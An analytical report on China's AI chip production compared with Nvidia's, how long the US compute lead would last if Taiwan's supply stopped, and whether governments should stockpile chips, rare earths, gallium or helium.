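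Huawei's network of fabs spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up 27 percent from the year before. These purchases help explain why Chinese wafer capacity kept growing after export controls tightened, although nobody has published how many of the machines remain unused. They don't help with extreme ultraviolet lithography, because China had no such machines to stockpile.

### Huawei's targets and other forecasts

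In September 2026, Huawei brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, and it promises a new chip every year until 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. Each generation is supposed to double the computing power of the one before. Huawei also admitted that it can't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

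An earlier launch increases total output only if the new chip does more computing per gigabyte of scarce memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a revision of the Huawei study, dated a week after the announcement, that keeps the 4 and 1 percent estimates.

Some forecasters are more optimistic. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one product cycle behind in HBM, with CXMT shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026 and HBM4 due in 2027. That looks too optimistic given CXMT's low yields and disappointing test results. Morgan Stanley's analysts think the effective gap is narrowing because Huawei is improving its packaging, networking and software together. That may be true for a customer comparing complete systems, but those improvements don't increase the supply of memory.

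Huawei also expects its AI chip revenue to reach about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Some of this growth reflects Nvidia's collapse in the Chinese market, and Huawei can dominate that market while China remains short of chips.

In its optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China starts two million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some estimates, and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at least 12 times the 2028 forecast. That would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, and Nvidia will have had two more years to grow by 2030. The calculation is rough because it relies on a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

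### What China has in use

Domestic production supplies only some of the AI chips installed in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is three quarters of Huawei's expected output for 2026 and, by the same estimate, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. Since 2022, about 10 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States.

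Legal imports could matter more than smuggling or new factories. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A shift in American or Chinese trade policy could therefore change China's supply faster than SMIC or CXMT can.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what domestic chips have achieved so far. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements:

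| Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 104,000 |
| Early 2028 (forecast) | 141,000 |

The site's capacity quadrupled in 14 months, about as fast as the record for the world's largest data centre has been growing. It now has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 and matches the largest American site of August 2024. It runs on 910B and 910C chips, so stockpiled TSMC dies and Korean memory probably supplied much of its capacity.

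Construction has not been the main problem. The first building opened 20 months after crews began clearing the land, which is faster than the typical American project. Horinger uses about two and a half times as much electricity per H100-equivalent as the Abilene site in Texas, but China has spare power. The forecast is much slower growth from now on, because only one further building was under construction in August. If the capacity of the world's largest site keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger's capacity will be about 3 percent as large in early 2028.

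### Can manufacturing scale close the gap?

China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars by building enormous factories for a large home market, and it might do the same with chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) argues that China is the only country with a credible path to supplying nearly the whole AI industry by itself, from raw materials to robots, and that Americans focus too much on the chips and models in which they lead.

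Rhodium Group accepts that export controls keep China's total computing power well below the American level, and that catching up depends on a complete domestic supply chain. It argues that China can gain a great deal in the meantime by putting cheaper AI models into factories and devices. That could well happen, but it would limit the damage from the chip shortage without reducing the shortage itself.

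Ordinary memory is the best evidence that scale can work for chips as well. CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, and analysts expect it to triple its wafer capacity by 2030. It uses only about 9 percent of its wafers for HBM. A wartime government might make it use half, which could in principle raise HBM output almost sixfold. But CXMT would need far more equipment for stacking the memory, and even six times as many chips with Chinese HBM would amount to about 3 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output.

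The quality of each unit matters more for chips than for solar panels. A manufacturer can make up for slightly less efficient panels by selling more of them, but Huawei would need about 45 million Ascend 950s to equal Nvidia's computing power in 2026, 30 times as many as it will make. Nvidia's best chip is now about seven times as fast as Huawei's on paper, and Epoch AI expects it to be 17.5 times as fast in 2027. More Chinese factories would reduce the memory shortage, but by 2028 weaker chips would account for almost half of the remaining gap in multiplicative terms.

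Huawei's answer is to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking suits China better than advanced lithography because China has a strong packaging industry and can still import most of the bonding machines. The difficulty is that stacking lowers yields. If 70 percent of small phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will. At the same defect rate, only 1 to 2 percent of stacks made from 800 mm² dies will work. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to ship its own stacked chips.

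Forecasts for Chinese HBM alone imply that Huawei's disadvantage will halve between 2026 and 2028, from about 200 times to 100 times. If it kept halving every two years, Huawei would catch up in the early 2040s. That date is unreliable, because a Chinese lithography machine or a large supply of foreign memory could bring it forward by years, and another big improvement in Nvidia's chips could push it back.

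## What are existing AI chips worth if new supply stops?

Huawei makes so little computing power compared with Nvidia that China's best chance of catching up soon might be for American supply to stop, which could happen if a war or blockade halted production in Taiwan. American data centres would keep running, because installed chips don't need the factory that made them. But the United States would stop adding computing power, and with chip sales more than doubling every year, it was counting on new chips for most of its future capacity.

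### How much of the world's compute is new?

Suppose that annual sales of compute always grow 2.5-fold, roughly their pace since 2024. If the latest year's sales are 1, sales were 0.4 the year before, 0.16 the year before that, and so on. The whole series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67, so the latest year accounts for 60 percent of all the compute anyone has ever sold. For annual growth by a factor of *g*:

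*share sold in the last n years = 1 − 1/gⁿ*

The last two years of shipments account for 84 percent of the stock, and the last three for 94 percent. Epoch AI likewise notes that two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

After a year without new supply, a country therefore has 40 percent of the compute it expected to have, and after two years it has 16 percent, even if none of its chips fail.

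The amount of compute in operation would keep rising for a while after a halt because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, delivered chips can take weeks or months to install. At 2.5-fold growth, the latest month's deliveries make up 7 percent of all compute ever sold, and the latest three months' make up 21 percent. But chip companies often deliver to server assemblers first, and any chips at an assembler in Taiwan would be stuck there.

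### How long would the American lead last?

Epoch AI's estimate that 72 percent of new compute since 2022 went to the United States and 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, implies a lead of 7.2 to 1. If the American stock stopped growing and China's grew by a factor of *g* each year, the two would be equal after

*T = ln(7.2) / ln(g)* years.

| Yearly growth of China's stock | US lead after one year | Equal stocks after | Equal computing done since the halt after |
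|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.8 to 1 | 4.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 2 times | 3.6 to 1 | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.9 to 1 | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that no American chips fail, that the United States finds no other supplier, and that China's growth continues undisturbed. A real halt would also cut off the TSMC-made chips that China imports or smuggles.

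The last column adds up all the computing each side has done since the halt. This total matters if progress depends on accumulated experiments, because China would first have to make up for the years in which American chips did more computing. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute to both oil and steel production capacity. Steel capacity is the better comparison for installed chips, since using a chip doesn't consume it.

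Growth of 1.5 times a year is closer to what China could manage alone. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in through 2025 were a third of China's compute, the total was about two million, and Huawei's expected output for 2026 would add 44 percent. But some of Huawei's new chips use stockpiled foreign memory that is running out, and Chinese output would have to rise by about half every year to sustain that growth rate, so parity could easily take longer than 4.9 years.

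Doubling the initial lead delays parity by only nine months if China's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, or by 20 months if it grows 1.5-fold. Errors in the data therefore have a limited effect too. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If customs records missed some of these and China's true share is 15 percent, parity comes five months earlier at the faster growth rate and a year earlier at the slower one.

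Export policy could change the lead by about as much. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Strict enforcement of export controls would widen the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the gap would be between 5 and 17 times, depending on how quickly China expands chip production. Under a looser policy, it would peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. China does not reach parity this decade even in the scenario most favourable to it. In the illustration above, where American supply stops, China could reach parity within about two years.

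### How do chips lose value?

In normal times, chips lose value mainly because better ones appear. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49 percent a year, buying the same amount of compute new will cost 67 percent as much after one year, 45 percent after two and 30 percent after three.

A shortage can outweigh this effect. CNAS reported in May 2026 that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier. Meta said it would keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough. A complete halt would presumably raise the value of old chips much further, since buyers would have no newer ones to buy instead.

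Electricity is rarely a reason to switch off a working chip. Power costs a new American data centre less than 5 percent of its revenue, so the rental income from a chip with the same power use could fall by nine tenths and still cover its electricity. Power matters more when a site has none to spare, because replacing old chips with newer ones provides more computing for the same electricity. But owners can't do this when no newer chips are available.

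Failures are different, because a halt makes them harder to replace. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact lifetime is controversial. Its sales totals ignore retirements, which is reasonable while old chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock. Without new supply, the stock would shrink according to

*S(t) = S(0) × (1 − f)ᵗ*

where *f* is the share that fails each year. If 5 percent fail, 86 percent are left after three years, and if 10 percent fail, 73 percent are left. These rates are assumptions, and failures would rise if the chips wore out with age. At 10 percent a year, American losses would bring parity forward by a year in the slow case above and by less than three months in the fast one.

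A small amount of continued production would prevent this decline. Sales over the last year equal 60 percent of the stock, so replacing 10 percent of the chips takes only a sixth of that year's output. Factories outside Taiwan might therefore maintain the installed base long before they could expand it.

### Should a government store chips or borrow them?

Storing unused chips in case supply stops would be expensive for a government. At the late-2025 rent of $4 an hour per chip, storing 100,000 H200s that customers would otherwise use 70 percent of the time forgoes about $2.5 billion a year in revenue, although some of that would have paid for electricity and the building. After two years in storage, the same computing power would cost less than half as much to buy new. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year during that time, the reserve's share of it would fall by 84 percent.

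If the owner runs the chips instead of storing them, nearly all of them will still be available when supply stops. They will also already have power and cooling, whereas a government that stored chips would have to keep a data centre idle as well.

The strongest reason to store chips is to have spares. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, owners would need spares equal to about 15 percent of the installed base to cover three years of failures, or three months of recent sales. But this stock would have to grow 2.5-fold every year to keep up with the installed base, and while chips are scarce, each spare is a chip that a customer could have used immediately.

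Most proposals for a compute reserve involve machines that are already in use. The White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Blueprint* (2021) proposed a reserve of computers across several sectors that the government could call on in a national crisis. It drew on the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the United States had set up in 2020. South Korea planned to acquire 10,000 advanced chips in 2025 to keep up with other countries in AI, which requires running the chips, although Fortune (2025) compared the plan to government reserves of fuel and food.

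OpenAI asked Congress for something similar in May 2026. In a letter, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for "strategic compute", a supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff reserved for government use. Lehane compared it to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve but acknowledged differences. The most important difference is that chips become obsolete and stored oil doesn't. Lehane therefore asked for compute that is "refreshable", which makes the proposal a continuing purchase programme.

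Lehane's best example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was already available when researchers wanted to run OpenAI's o3 model. The argument about delays is sound, since new models arrive every few months and data centres take much longer to build. OpenAI would also benefit commercially, because the government would use the new capacity to run models like OpenAI's.

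Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force major at Georgetown University, opposes stockpiling chips for the military. In QOSHE's *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), she argues that the armed forces should be able to take over some commercial data centre capacity in an emergency. Her model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which gives the military access to commercial aircraft it does not own. Companies spent an estimated $320 billion on AI hardware in 2025, so a government stockpile would duplicate a small part of what they already have and compete with them for scarce chips.

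If the US government took over 5 percent of the compute in the United States, it would have more than a third as much as all of China has. It would need only a few contracts, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute.

But Epoch AI notes that these companies rent much of it to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and use the rest for their own models and for products such as advertising. Epoch can't tell which use is largest. Taking chips from advertising would cost the owners money, while taking them from a leading AI developer could slow the research the government wants to protect.

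Security rules are the main obstacle to Carroll's plan. Classified work has to run in government-controlled facilities with American staff, but commercial sites may employ foreign nationals. Carroll wants to use software that isolates the work and leaves no sensitive data behind, but admits these controls are not foolproof. The military would have to approve and test them before a crisis, or it would lose the days or weeks it hoped to save.

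*An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group* (Newkirk, 2025) proposes a physical reserve of microelectronics based on a common chip design. Such a reserve makes more sense for simple, slow-changing parts that many products can share than for AI processors, which change every year or two and work only with particular servers and networking equipment.

### What would stop if Taiwan stopped?

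In January 2026, 94 percent of American imports of graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, came from Taiwan, according to the economics consultancy Chmura. This dependence extends beyond TSMC's fabs and packaging plants. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026), Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, and AMD's rival system also relies on Taiwanese companies, including the server makers Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec.

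High-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea, would be less affected, but CNAS notes that advanced processor fabs also make parts of memory chips.

TSMC's Arizona fab is the closest thing to a replacement for Taiwan's fabs. It makes 4-nanometre chips, including some for Nvidia, so it could keep making an older generation after production of the newest chips stopped. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick pointed out in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (August 2025) that even these chips had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. They thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

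Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs, but their processes differ from TSMC's, so Nvidia couldn't send them its existing designs unchanged. Engineers would have to adapt the designs, make test chips and raise the yield, which would probably take more than a year. Switching to Intel's packaging would also require redesign, because the package and the processor have to fit each other.

| Time since the halt | Possible sources of additional compute |
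|---|---|
| First few months | Chips and servers that had already left Taiwan |
| First year | 4-nanometre chips from Arizona, if someone outside Taiwan can package them |
| One to three years | 3-nanometre chips from Arizona, where production is due to start in late 2027, and designs adapted for Samsung or Intel |
| Three to five years | Full output from fabs that companies started building after the halt |

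This sequence is rough and probably optimistic. It assumes that TSMC's American fabs could run without engineers, parts and research from Taiwan, and that builders could still get equipment. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China. The share is small, but China would probably cut off this supply in a war, and a single missing part can delay a whole factory.

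If these sources together provided a tenth of the previous year's output, they would add about 6 percent a year to the stock, roughly offsetting failures at the lower rate assumed above. Before the halt, the stock had been growing 150 percent a year.

### Who would lose more?

For AI alone, the United States would lose much more than China. It receives most of the world's new compute, and nearly all of that depends on Taiwan. Huawei now gets most of its processors from SMIC. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using foreign fabs such as TSMC's for advanced chips, which suggests Beijing already expects to manage without them.

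The effect on the whole economy would probably be the reverse. In October 2026, Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Carey traced chips through both economies using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. Chinese factories build much of the world's electronics, so many would have to slow down or close without imported chips.

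An earlier report, prepared for the Semiconductor Industry Association in 2022, also found that China would lose more than the United States, but by a smaller margin. It found that a blockade of Taiwan could reduce American output by 11 percent and Chinese output by 16 percent, according to Finviz, which cites the New York Times. Insurance Journal (2026) reports a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of global output.

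These estimates conflict with the result of a RAND tabletop exercise. Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, asked American officials and representatives of chip-using industries to respond to a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. The players found no good short-term options, and the United States never gained an advantage.

One reason for the difference may be that RAND's scenarios included a peaceful unification, in which the fabs could survive under Chinese control. China could then decide who received the chips, whereas a war that destroyed the fabs would deprive both countries. The exercise also tested whether the American side could find a useful response, which a country may lack even if it is less exposed than its rival. Martin and colleagues expected that supporting Taiwanese resistance could cause economic turbulence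 too long and widespread for American politicians to endure.

The exercise is weaker evidence about the present because it took place before TSMC began production in Arizona, and most players didn't know how long it would take to replace Taiwanese supply. Martin and colleagues argued that the side better able to withstand a disruption has the advantage, and that this could deter China if that side were the United States. Carey's estimate suggests that it is in economic terms, but Chinese leaders might accept greater losses than American voters would.

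### Would installed chips decide a short contest?

Some forecasters expect a short period to decide the competition in AI, mainly because of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group says the full version, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be close. Anthropic and supporters of strict export controls believe the United States has a limited time to use its lead in compute. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others expect gradual progress and want China to remain dependent on American chips. Both companies have a commercial interest in this debate, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

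If the decisive period comes within two years, new fabs can't affect it, because they take three to five years to reach full output. For the same reason, the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Taiwanese investment in American factories will matter in time. In the illustration, the United States would still have about three to five times China's compute a year after losing its supply of new chips.

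But it is less certain that more compute would decide the outcome. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". A compute lead of 7.2 to 1 equals more than two years of growth at the recent pace, yet most observers think American models are only months ahead in quality. Chinese developers have evidently achieved a lot with less compute. American models may have helped, since some Chinese developers are accused of *distillation*, or training a model on another model's answers.

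Total compute more directly affects how many copies of a model a country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the United States could still use its larger supply of chips to transform its economy. If AI systems do most of the research in a decisive period, a country that can run several times as many of them has a large advantage even if the models are equally good. The advantage is smaller if success depends on one new idea.

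A halt could also make the contest longer. Suppose a decisive system needs five times as much compute as American developers have now. At the recent pace, they would have it in 21 months. Without new chips, they would have to take capacity from other users or find more efficient methods. China's stock would have to grow 36-fold to reach the same level, which would take nearly four years even at 2.5-fold annual growth. Factories that were too slow to matter before the halt might then have time to produce.

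In a contest of five years or more, production matters more than initial chip stocks. After five years, China would have caught up in the slow illustration and would have almost 14 times as much compute in the fast one. In reality, the United States and its allies would also be building fabs, so the result would depend on whose production recovered or grew sooner.

This affects China's reasons for attacking Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that Beijing may see its opportunity shrinking, because cutting off Taiwan's chips will hurt the United States less once chips made in Arizona can replace them. They still expect political motives to dominate, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that Beijing wanted unification long before AI became important.

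The arithmetic also makes an attack less attractive as a way to win in AI. If Chinese leaders expect the contest to end within a year, stopping new supply would still leave them well behind. If they expect it to last for decades, they can build their own fabs without a war. An attack could help most if the decisive period were roughly two to five years away, but Chinese leaders would have to be confident about that timing and how fast their factories could grow during a war.

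## When do reserves of minerals, gases and parts help?

Gallium metal bought in 2026 will be just as useful in 2036, unlike an AI chip, which soon falls behind newer models. Several other inputs to chips, motors and missiles also age slowly, and factories need so little of them that a year's supply is cheap. Storing them can keep a factory running while its owner looks for another supplier.

### Which inputs suit storage?

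A material or part is a good candidate for a reserve if it comes from few suppliers, takes a long time to replace, keeps well and costs little compared with the goods that depend on it. *Chained to China*, from the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China (USCC), uses similar conditions to judge where American supply chains are vulnerable. It treats being hard to store as a danger in itself, because buyers can't prepare for a cutoff by stocking up.

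Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, meet every condition for a useful reserve. According to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, China refined 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94 percent of its sintered permanent magnets, the kind used in electric motors. Equipment for a new plant outside China can take several years to arrive. The IEA estimates that storing a year of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of only about $200 million. If China fully enforced the controls it announced in October 2025, $6.5 trillion a year of production elsewhere would be at risk.

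The $6.5 trillion overstates the likely loss, because manufacturers would find some substitutes. But suppose a reserve prevented just 1 percent of it, or $65 billion. If the $200 million is a yearly cost, the reserve would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a full cutoff was above 0.3 percent a year. Governments would also have to buy the metal, though they could sell it later.

| Input | Scale of use | How long it keeps | Suitability for storage |
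|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, germanium | Hundreds of tonnes a year worldwide | Many years as metal | Very good |
| Rare earth magnets | China exported about 57,000 tonnes in 2025 | Years, if coated against corrosion | Good, but each motor needs its own shape |
| Helium | About 170 million cubic metres a year worldwide | 35–48 days as a liquid, years in a cavern | Good only with access to a cavern |
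| Neon, for the lasers in many lithography machines | Small amounts per fab | Years in cylinders | Good |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on wafers | A few millilitres per coat | Months | Poor beyond a short buffer |
| Spare parts for chipmaking tools | Specific to each machine | Often years | Good while the machine is in use |

A government that stored ordinary gallium might have no way to turn it into chips. Chips need extremely pure gallium, and IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) finds that only one or two specialised suppliers provide the equipment for refining it.

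### China's rare earth controls

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe temporarily cut production or closed plants. Ford stopped its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May (Lin, 2026, *'On par with what the DoD pursued during the Cold War'*) because the stock in its supply chain had lasted less than two months.

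China exported 57,392 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2025, according to customs data cited by S&P Global. That was only 1.3 percent less than the year before, a drop equal to about five days of exports. Much of the damage came from a gap in supply lasting a few months, so a reserve covering two or three months of use would probably have kept the car plants open. But the annual total may hide a longer shortage of magnets with heavy rare earths, and an analyst quoted by S&P Global said exports were reaching fewer countries than before the controls.

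Offering more money doesn't help if the seller has no export licence. Carmakers could have paid more, since tripling rare earth prices would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. By April 2026, dysprosium and terbium, two heavy rare earths, cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA. Gallium showed a similar gap, and germanium cost almost three times as much.

The supply of heavy rare earths remained unreliable. MiningSEE's *China Slashes Dysprosium and Terbium Exports, Tightening Global Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Chinese dysprosium exports fell by almost 75 percent in January 2026 from a year earlier and nearly stopped in February. A consultant told S&P Global that bottlenecks outside China would last through 2027 while companies build new plants.

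China suspended the broader October controls for a year, then extended the suspension by two months in November 2026 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). It also suspended its curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). The truce gives American buyers time to build stocks. But the April 2025 licensing rules still apply to the heavy rare earths, and USCC notes that China can use licence applications to identify the final customers. China could easily notice and refuse an unusually large order.

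### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran removed a much larger share of the world's helium for much longer, yet chip factories kept running. They use the gas for cooling because it carries heat away quickly. Qatar, which extracts helium from natural gas, normally supplies about 30 percent of the world total. Iranian attacks halted production there early in the war, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped shipments.

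The helium market had a small surplus before the war. Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* puts world supply at that time at about 184 million cubic metres a year and demand at about 170 million. Without Qatar, supply would be 129 million, 41 million short of demand. Chip companies use about a quarter of all helium, or a little over 42 million cubic metres, so the shortfall would be about as large as their entire consumption.

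Asian chipmakers looked especially vulnerable. South Korea got 64.7 percent of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its rare gas imports from Qatar, up from 46 percent four years earlier. Chipmakers can keep only about a month and a half of liquid helium on hand before it starts to warm up, a former gas industry executive said in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*.

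The first buffer was helium already in transit. Containers filled before the war took several weeks to reach Asia, which delayed the shortage, an industry consultant told Fortune (2026) in March. Gas companies then drew on helium stored in underground caverns. *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) cites a Moody's analyst's estimate that the caverns held more than a year's supply for the chip industry. By the figures above, this would also cover the whole world's shortfall for about a year. A single cavern that the gas company Linde opened in Texas in 2025 can hold over 3 billion cubic feet (85 million cubic metres), though it may contain less than that.

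Chipmakers also had the money to outbid other helium users. Spot prices more than doubled early in the war, but spot sales normally make up only about 2 percent of the market, so most customers paid contract prices. Contract prices rose too, with Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announcing average increases of more than 30 percent from July (DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026)). A consultant quoted by Zawya expected suppliers to give chipmakers about 95 percent of what they needed and to cut supplies for welding and party balloons more deeply.

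Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, found no measurable effect on chip production after ten weeks. In early November, about 30 percent of the helium supply was still missing, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). A chemist interviewed for the piece had not heard of any plant closing, although one of the three companies that supply Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota was restricting deliveries. If the caverns had started with only enough helium to fill the shortfall for a year, and had filled all of it, two thirds of their helium would have been gone by then. Other users probably made it last longer by cutting their consumption.

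The rare earth cut was much smaller over a year, but it stopped factories because carmakers had little in stock and couldn't get around the licences by paying more. Helium users had a large reserve and an open market, where high prices shifted the gas from balloons to chipmaking.

Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China banned them temporarily in July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). Taiwan, South Korea and Japan now buy more helium from the United States than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Helium stored in a Texas cavern helps them only while ships can reach them and the United States is willing to sell. If Taiwan were blockaded, its fabs might have enough liquid helium for about six weeks, or longer if they recycled it or cut their use.

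### How much have governments bought?

Project Vault, the largest new American programme, began in February 2026 with an announced $12 billion. Most of this is a loan of up to $10 billion from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a US government lender. Private investors would add $1.67 billion, and manufacturers would pay upfront fees, according to Global Trade Review's *Critical mineral stockpile project wins ‘largest ever’ US Exim loan*. In return, manufacturers can draw on stored materials during market disruptions (EXIM's *What is Project Vault and the U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve?*). Particle.news' *U.S. Launches $12 Billion 'Project Vault' Critical Minerals Reserve* describes the goal as a 60-day buffer and lists General Motors, Boeing and Google among the members.

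The firmer commitments are smaller. In September, the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion to buy and store minerals (Baskaran, 2026, *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*), half of it from Mercuria (Mishra, 2026, *Mercuria pledges $500m to Project Vault minerals initiative*). In October, Project Vault was preparing $1 billion in loans to manufacturers (Jamasmie, 2026, *US Project Vault readies $1B loan blitz for industry*). The two sums may overlap, and neither measures how much metal is in storage.

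**The National Defense Stockpile** is older and has a narrower purpose. By law it serves national defence, so the government can't use it to steady prices for carmakers. Congress gave it another $2 billion in 2025. In September 2026 the Pentagon added a programme called FORTRESS America to keep minerals, fuel and munitions on American soil in case sabotage or cyberattacks disrupt factories and power grids. Lin expects it to take years to fill, even with a $2 billion tungsten deal, because the United States has had no commercial tungsten mine since 2015, when cheaper imports undercut domestic production.

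Japan and South Korea set stockpile targets in days of use. In 2020, Japan replaced its standard target of 60 days with a flexible one of up to 180 days for the metals most at risk. In 2023, South Korea planned to raise its average from 54 days to 100. These targets don't show how much of a particular metal either country has in storage.

**China** keeps the size of its state reserves secret but uses them more freely. In 2021, it sold copper, aluminium and zinc to lower prices. It moved to build a helium reserve in June 2026, a few weeks before banning exports.

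### How long would a magnet reserve last?

American demand for the most common type of rare earth magnet was about 48,000 tonnes in 2025, and domestic producers supplied only 300 tonnes of it. By the end of 2026, American companies are due to have capacity for about 5,000 tonnes a year. Suppose all imports stop at that point:

*months of cover = 12 × reserve ÷ (yearly use − yearly domestic output)*

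| Reserve | All users supplied | Use cut to a half | Use cut to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days (7,900 tonnes) | 2 months | 5 months | 14 months |
| 180 days (23,700 tonnes) | 7 months | 15 months | 41 months |
| One year (48,000 tonnes) | 13 months | 30 months | 82 months |

If new refineries and magnet plants reach full output after three years, none of these reserves can supply everyone in the meantime. Supplying everyone would take 129,000 tonnes if the plants produced nothing until then, or half that if their output rose at a constant rate. But a 180-day reserve would be enough if the government could limit use to the most important quarter of demand. Deciding in advance who gets the magnets could matter as much as buying more of them.

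Three years is probably optimistic for replacing Chinese supply entirely, since the equipment alone can take several years. The IEA expects existing plants outside China, with their planned expansions, to meet less than 20 percent of magnet demand outside China in 2035. The example also assumes that American plants can run without Chinese materials.

However, the American demand figure probably includes magnets inside imported motors and electronics, since China exported only 57,392 tonnes of magnets to the entire world. A reserve meant only to keep American factories open could therefore be smaller.

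Japan shows how much a buyer can adapt over a longer period. In 2010, China briefly cut off rare earth exports to Japan during a dispute over a collision at sea. Japan then spent about $1.2 billion on foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. Fifteen years later, its total rare earth demand was 30 percent lower, but it still got about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from over 90 percent. In the American example, a 30 percent drop in use would make the one-year reserve last 20 months instead of 13.

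### Objections to government reserves

A company that expects the government to rescue it in a shortage has less reason to pay for its own stock. If the government adds 60 days of supply and companies then cut their stocks by 30 days, the country gains only 30 days. The history of helium is consistent with this. Congress ordered the sale of the federal helium system in 2013, officials completed it in 2024, and Linde opened its large helium storage cavern the following year. But one case can't show that the sale caused the investment, and carmakers held little stock in 2025 even though they had no large civilian reserve to rely on. Charging manufacturers for access to a reserve, as Project Vault does, at least makes them pay for part of their insurance.

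Defence companies object that Project Vault will compete with them for scarce materials, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). This is plausible in small markets where supply is already tight, such as tungsten, whose price had risen sixfold by April 2026. Buying slowly, and mostly when prices are low, would reduce the problem but leave the country exposed to shortages for longer.

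Project Vault can buy from suppliers in any country, and CSIS's *Project Vault* acknowledges that some of its materials may come from China. This makes the reserve quicker to fill but doesn't help producers elsewhere. New refineries outside the dominant country cost about 50 percent more to operate, so they may fail once its cheap exports resume. A government could buy from them every year at a guaranteed price, which would fill the reserve and keep the refineries open, just as minimum orders keep a missile production line running.

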